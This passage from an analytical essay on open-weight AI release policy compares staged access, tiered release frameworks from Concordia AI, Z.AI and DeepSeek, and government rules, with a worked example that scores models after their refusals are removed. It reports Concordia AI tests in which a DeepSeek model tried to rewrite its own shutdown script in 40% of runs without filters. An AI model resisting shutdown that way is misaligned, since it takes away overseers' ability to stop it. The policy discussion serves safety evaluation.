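Thinking Machines proposes to widen access step by step. A small group of defenders would use the model through an online service, and some of them could also fine-tune it there. Safety researchers vetted by the company could study the model's internal activity. The public would then get monitored access, which would show the company how people try to misuse the model. The company would publish the weights last, if the evidence supports doing so. At each step, it intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

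Z.AI followed a similar course with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, security partners tested the model in controlled conditions before wider access began, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Hosted access gives defenders time to prepare, and it can reveal abilities that the developer's own tests missed. It is weaker evidence of what will happen after publication, because users of the hosted model still face the company's safeguards and can't freely retrain or steer it. Someone seriously planning misuse also has good reason to wait for the weights. Months of hosted use without incident therefore can't replace tests of the model with its refusals removed.

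Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. It also sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages it recommends. The proposal is sensible, but without stopping rules the stages could easily do no more than delay the release, and the company would publish the weights on schedule whatever it learned.

### Written conditions for release

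The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and versions that others alter. A yellow model calls for restricted or staged access, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. Since the green zone takes altered versions into account, a high refusal rate is not enough to put a model there. However, the framework gives no scores that separate the zones.

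DeepSeek published more specific conditions on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy covering four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, so a model with modest overall scores can still face strict conditions in one field.

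| Tier | Ability in one field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safety measures, tests without the online service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with leading closed models or above them | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a safety margin |

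This is a large change for the company. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2, released about a year earlier, didn't mention any safety testing before release. The policy also addresses the main objection to marginal risk. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, DeepSeek will record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

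The policy has a serious gap, at least as these reports describe it. DeepSeek tests a model without the filters that surround its online service but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so a model could be placed in the L1 tier simply because it refused the questions. Removing the filters does make a difference. ChinaTechNews reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without them and 12% with them.

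DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), found on 4 December that the document was no longer on the company's website.

### What governments require or propose

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of an openly licensed general-purpose model has additional duties if the model poses "systemic risk". Tse and colleagues list these duties as evaluations, adversarial testing, tracking and reporting of serious incidents, and protection against cyberattacks. Publishing the weights does not remove them. Someone who alters a model can become legally responsible as its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk.

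That last rule doesn't clearly cover guide models. A person who publishes a guide has altered only a small model, which may pose no systemic risk by itself. The large model is unchanged, and the dangerous combination exists only while someone runs the two together. A regulator might still hold the guide's publisher responsible, but the rule seems to have been written for altered copies of the large model.

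In the United States, the debate in July 2026 was largely about Chinese models. Officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using them. Amodei opposes such a ban because law-abiding American businesses are not the people most likely to carry out an attack. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and none for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He says the Trump administration had moved towards testing, and that testing would have to include China to be effective.

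Mandatory testing would put open and closed models under the same rule, but if regulators tested models with their refusals removed, a closed model could pass because of its other safeguards while an equally capable open one failed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, worry that more scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic sells only closed models. Published thresholds and independent testers would make such a rule harder to abuse.

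In China, the national standards committee TC260 has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people about the risks of a downloaded model. These recommendations do not cover when a developer should withhold a model. Observers have predicted since early 2025 that the government would eventually force developers to close their models, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that open releases have continued. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but might not last.

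### Three releases, worked through

Suppose three developers each have a new open-weight model ready, and independent evaluators test all three in the same dangerous field. The evaluators use retraining, weight editing and steering on both the new models and existing ones, and keep the highest score each model reaches. In this invented example, the best existing open-weight model scores 50 out of 100 and the best closed one scores 70. Experts judge that a model scoring 65 would give a novice serious help.

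| | Below existing open models | Level with them | Beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as released | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest score without refusals | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Reasonable decision | Publish | Stage the release, then probably publish | Keep the model hosted |

The first model is very probably weaker than the best existing open model. It scored 12 points lower on 200 test questions, with a margin of error of about 10 points on that gap. DeepSeek would place it in L1. Publishing it would add little to what is already available, and its users would lose something if the developer withheld it.

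Three findings could change the decision. A guide made from the developer's own small model might raise the score from 38 to 55. The model might run on an ordinary laptop, while the stronger one needs a server. Or the model might have a low total score but a high score on the one step where attackers usually fail, which would matter more than the total.

**Level with existing open models.** The second model scores 2 points higher than the best existing open model, well within the margin of error. On marginal risk alone, the developer could publish it at once. But if the best open-weight score rose from 30 to 50 over the past year, another year of the same progress would take it past 65, so this release would deserve more care than a 2-point difference suggests.

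The developer could give defenders hosted access for a few months while evaluators try more attacks and connect the model to search and other tools. If the highest score stays in the low fifties, publishing is reasonable. A score of 63 with tools would be a good reason to hold the weights back, because an untried attack could easily add the last 2 points. Evidence that defenders already cope well with models at this level would support a shorter delay. A lower score on the released version would not be a reason to shorten it, because that score would only measure the refusals.

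**Beyond existing open models.** The third model refuses almost everything, but without its refusals it is well above the experts' danger level. It belongs in DeepSeek's L3 tier and in the red zone of Tse and colleagues. The letter's signatories oppose prohibiting open weights as a category, but they set no limit that this developer could use to decide. If the developer keeps the model hosted, it can still publish the weights later and can give vetted defenders access.

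Better evidence about actual harm could justify a different decision. It might show that novices do no better with the model than with a search engine, which would mean the experts set the danger level too low. If the danger depends on specific facts, as it may in biology, the developer could train a version without those facts and show that it still scores near 45 after determined fine-tuning. Defences outside the model might also improve enough to make a score of 72 much less dangerous than it is today.

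The decision would be hardest if a competitor published a model that also scored 72. The developer's own release would then add little risk, and a purely relative test would allow it. But a second model could be cheaper to run or easier to steer than the first, and a policy of matching whatever competitors publish has no upper limit. A developer with a fixed limit would still withhold its weights, at some cost to its business and with less benefit to public safety than before.

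More refusal training would not change any of the three decisions. Every model might then score zero as released, but the scores without refusals would probably stay close to 38, 52 and 72.
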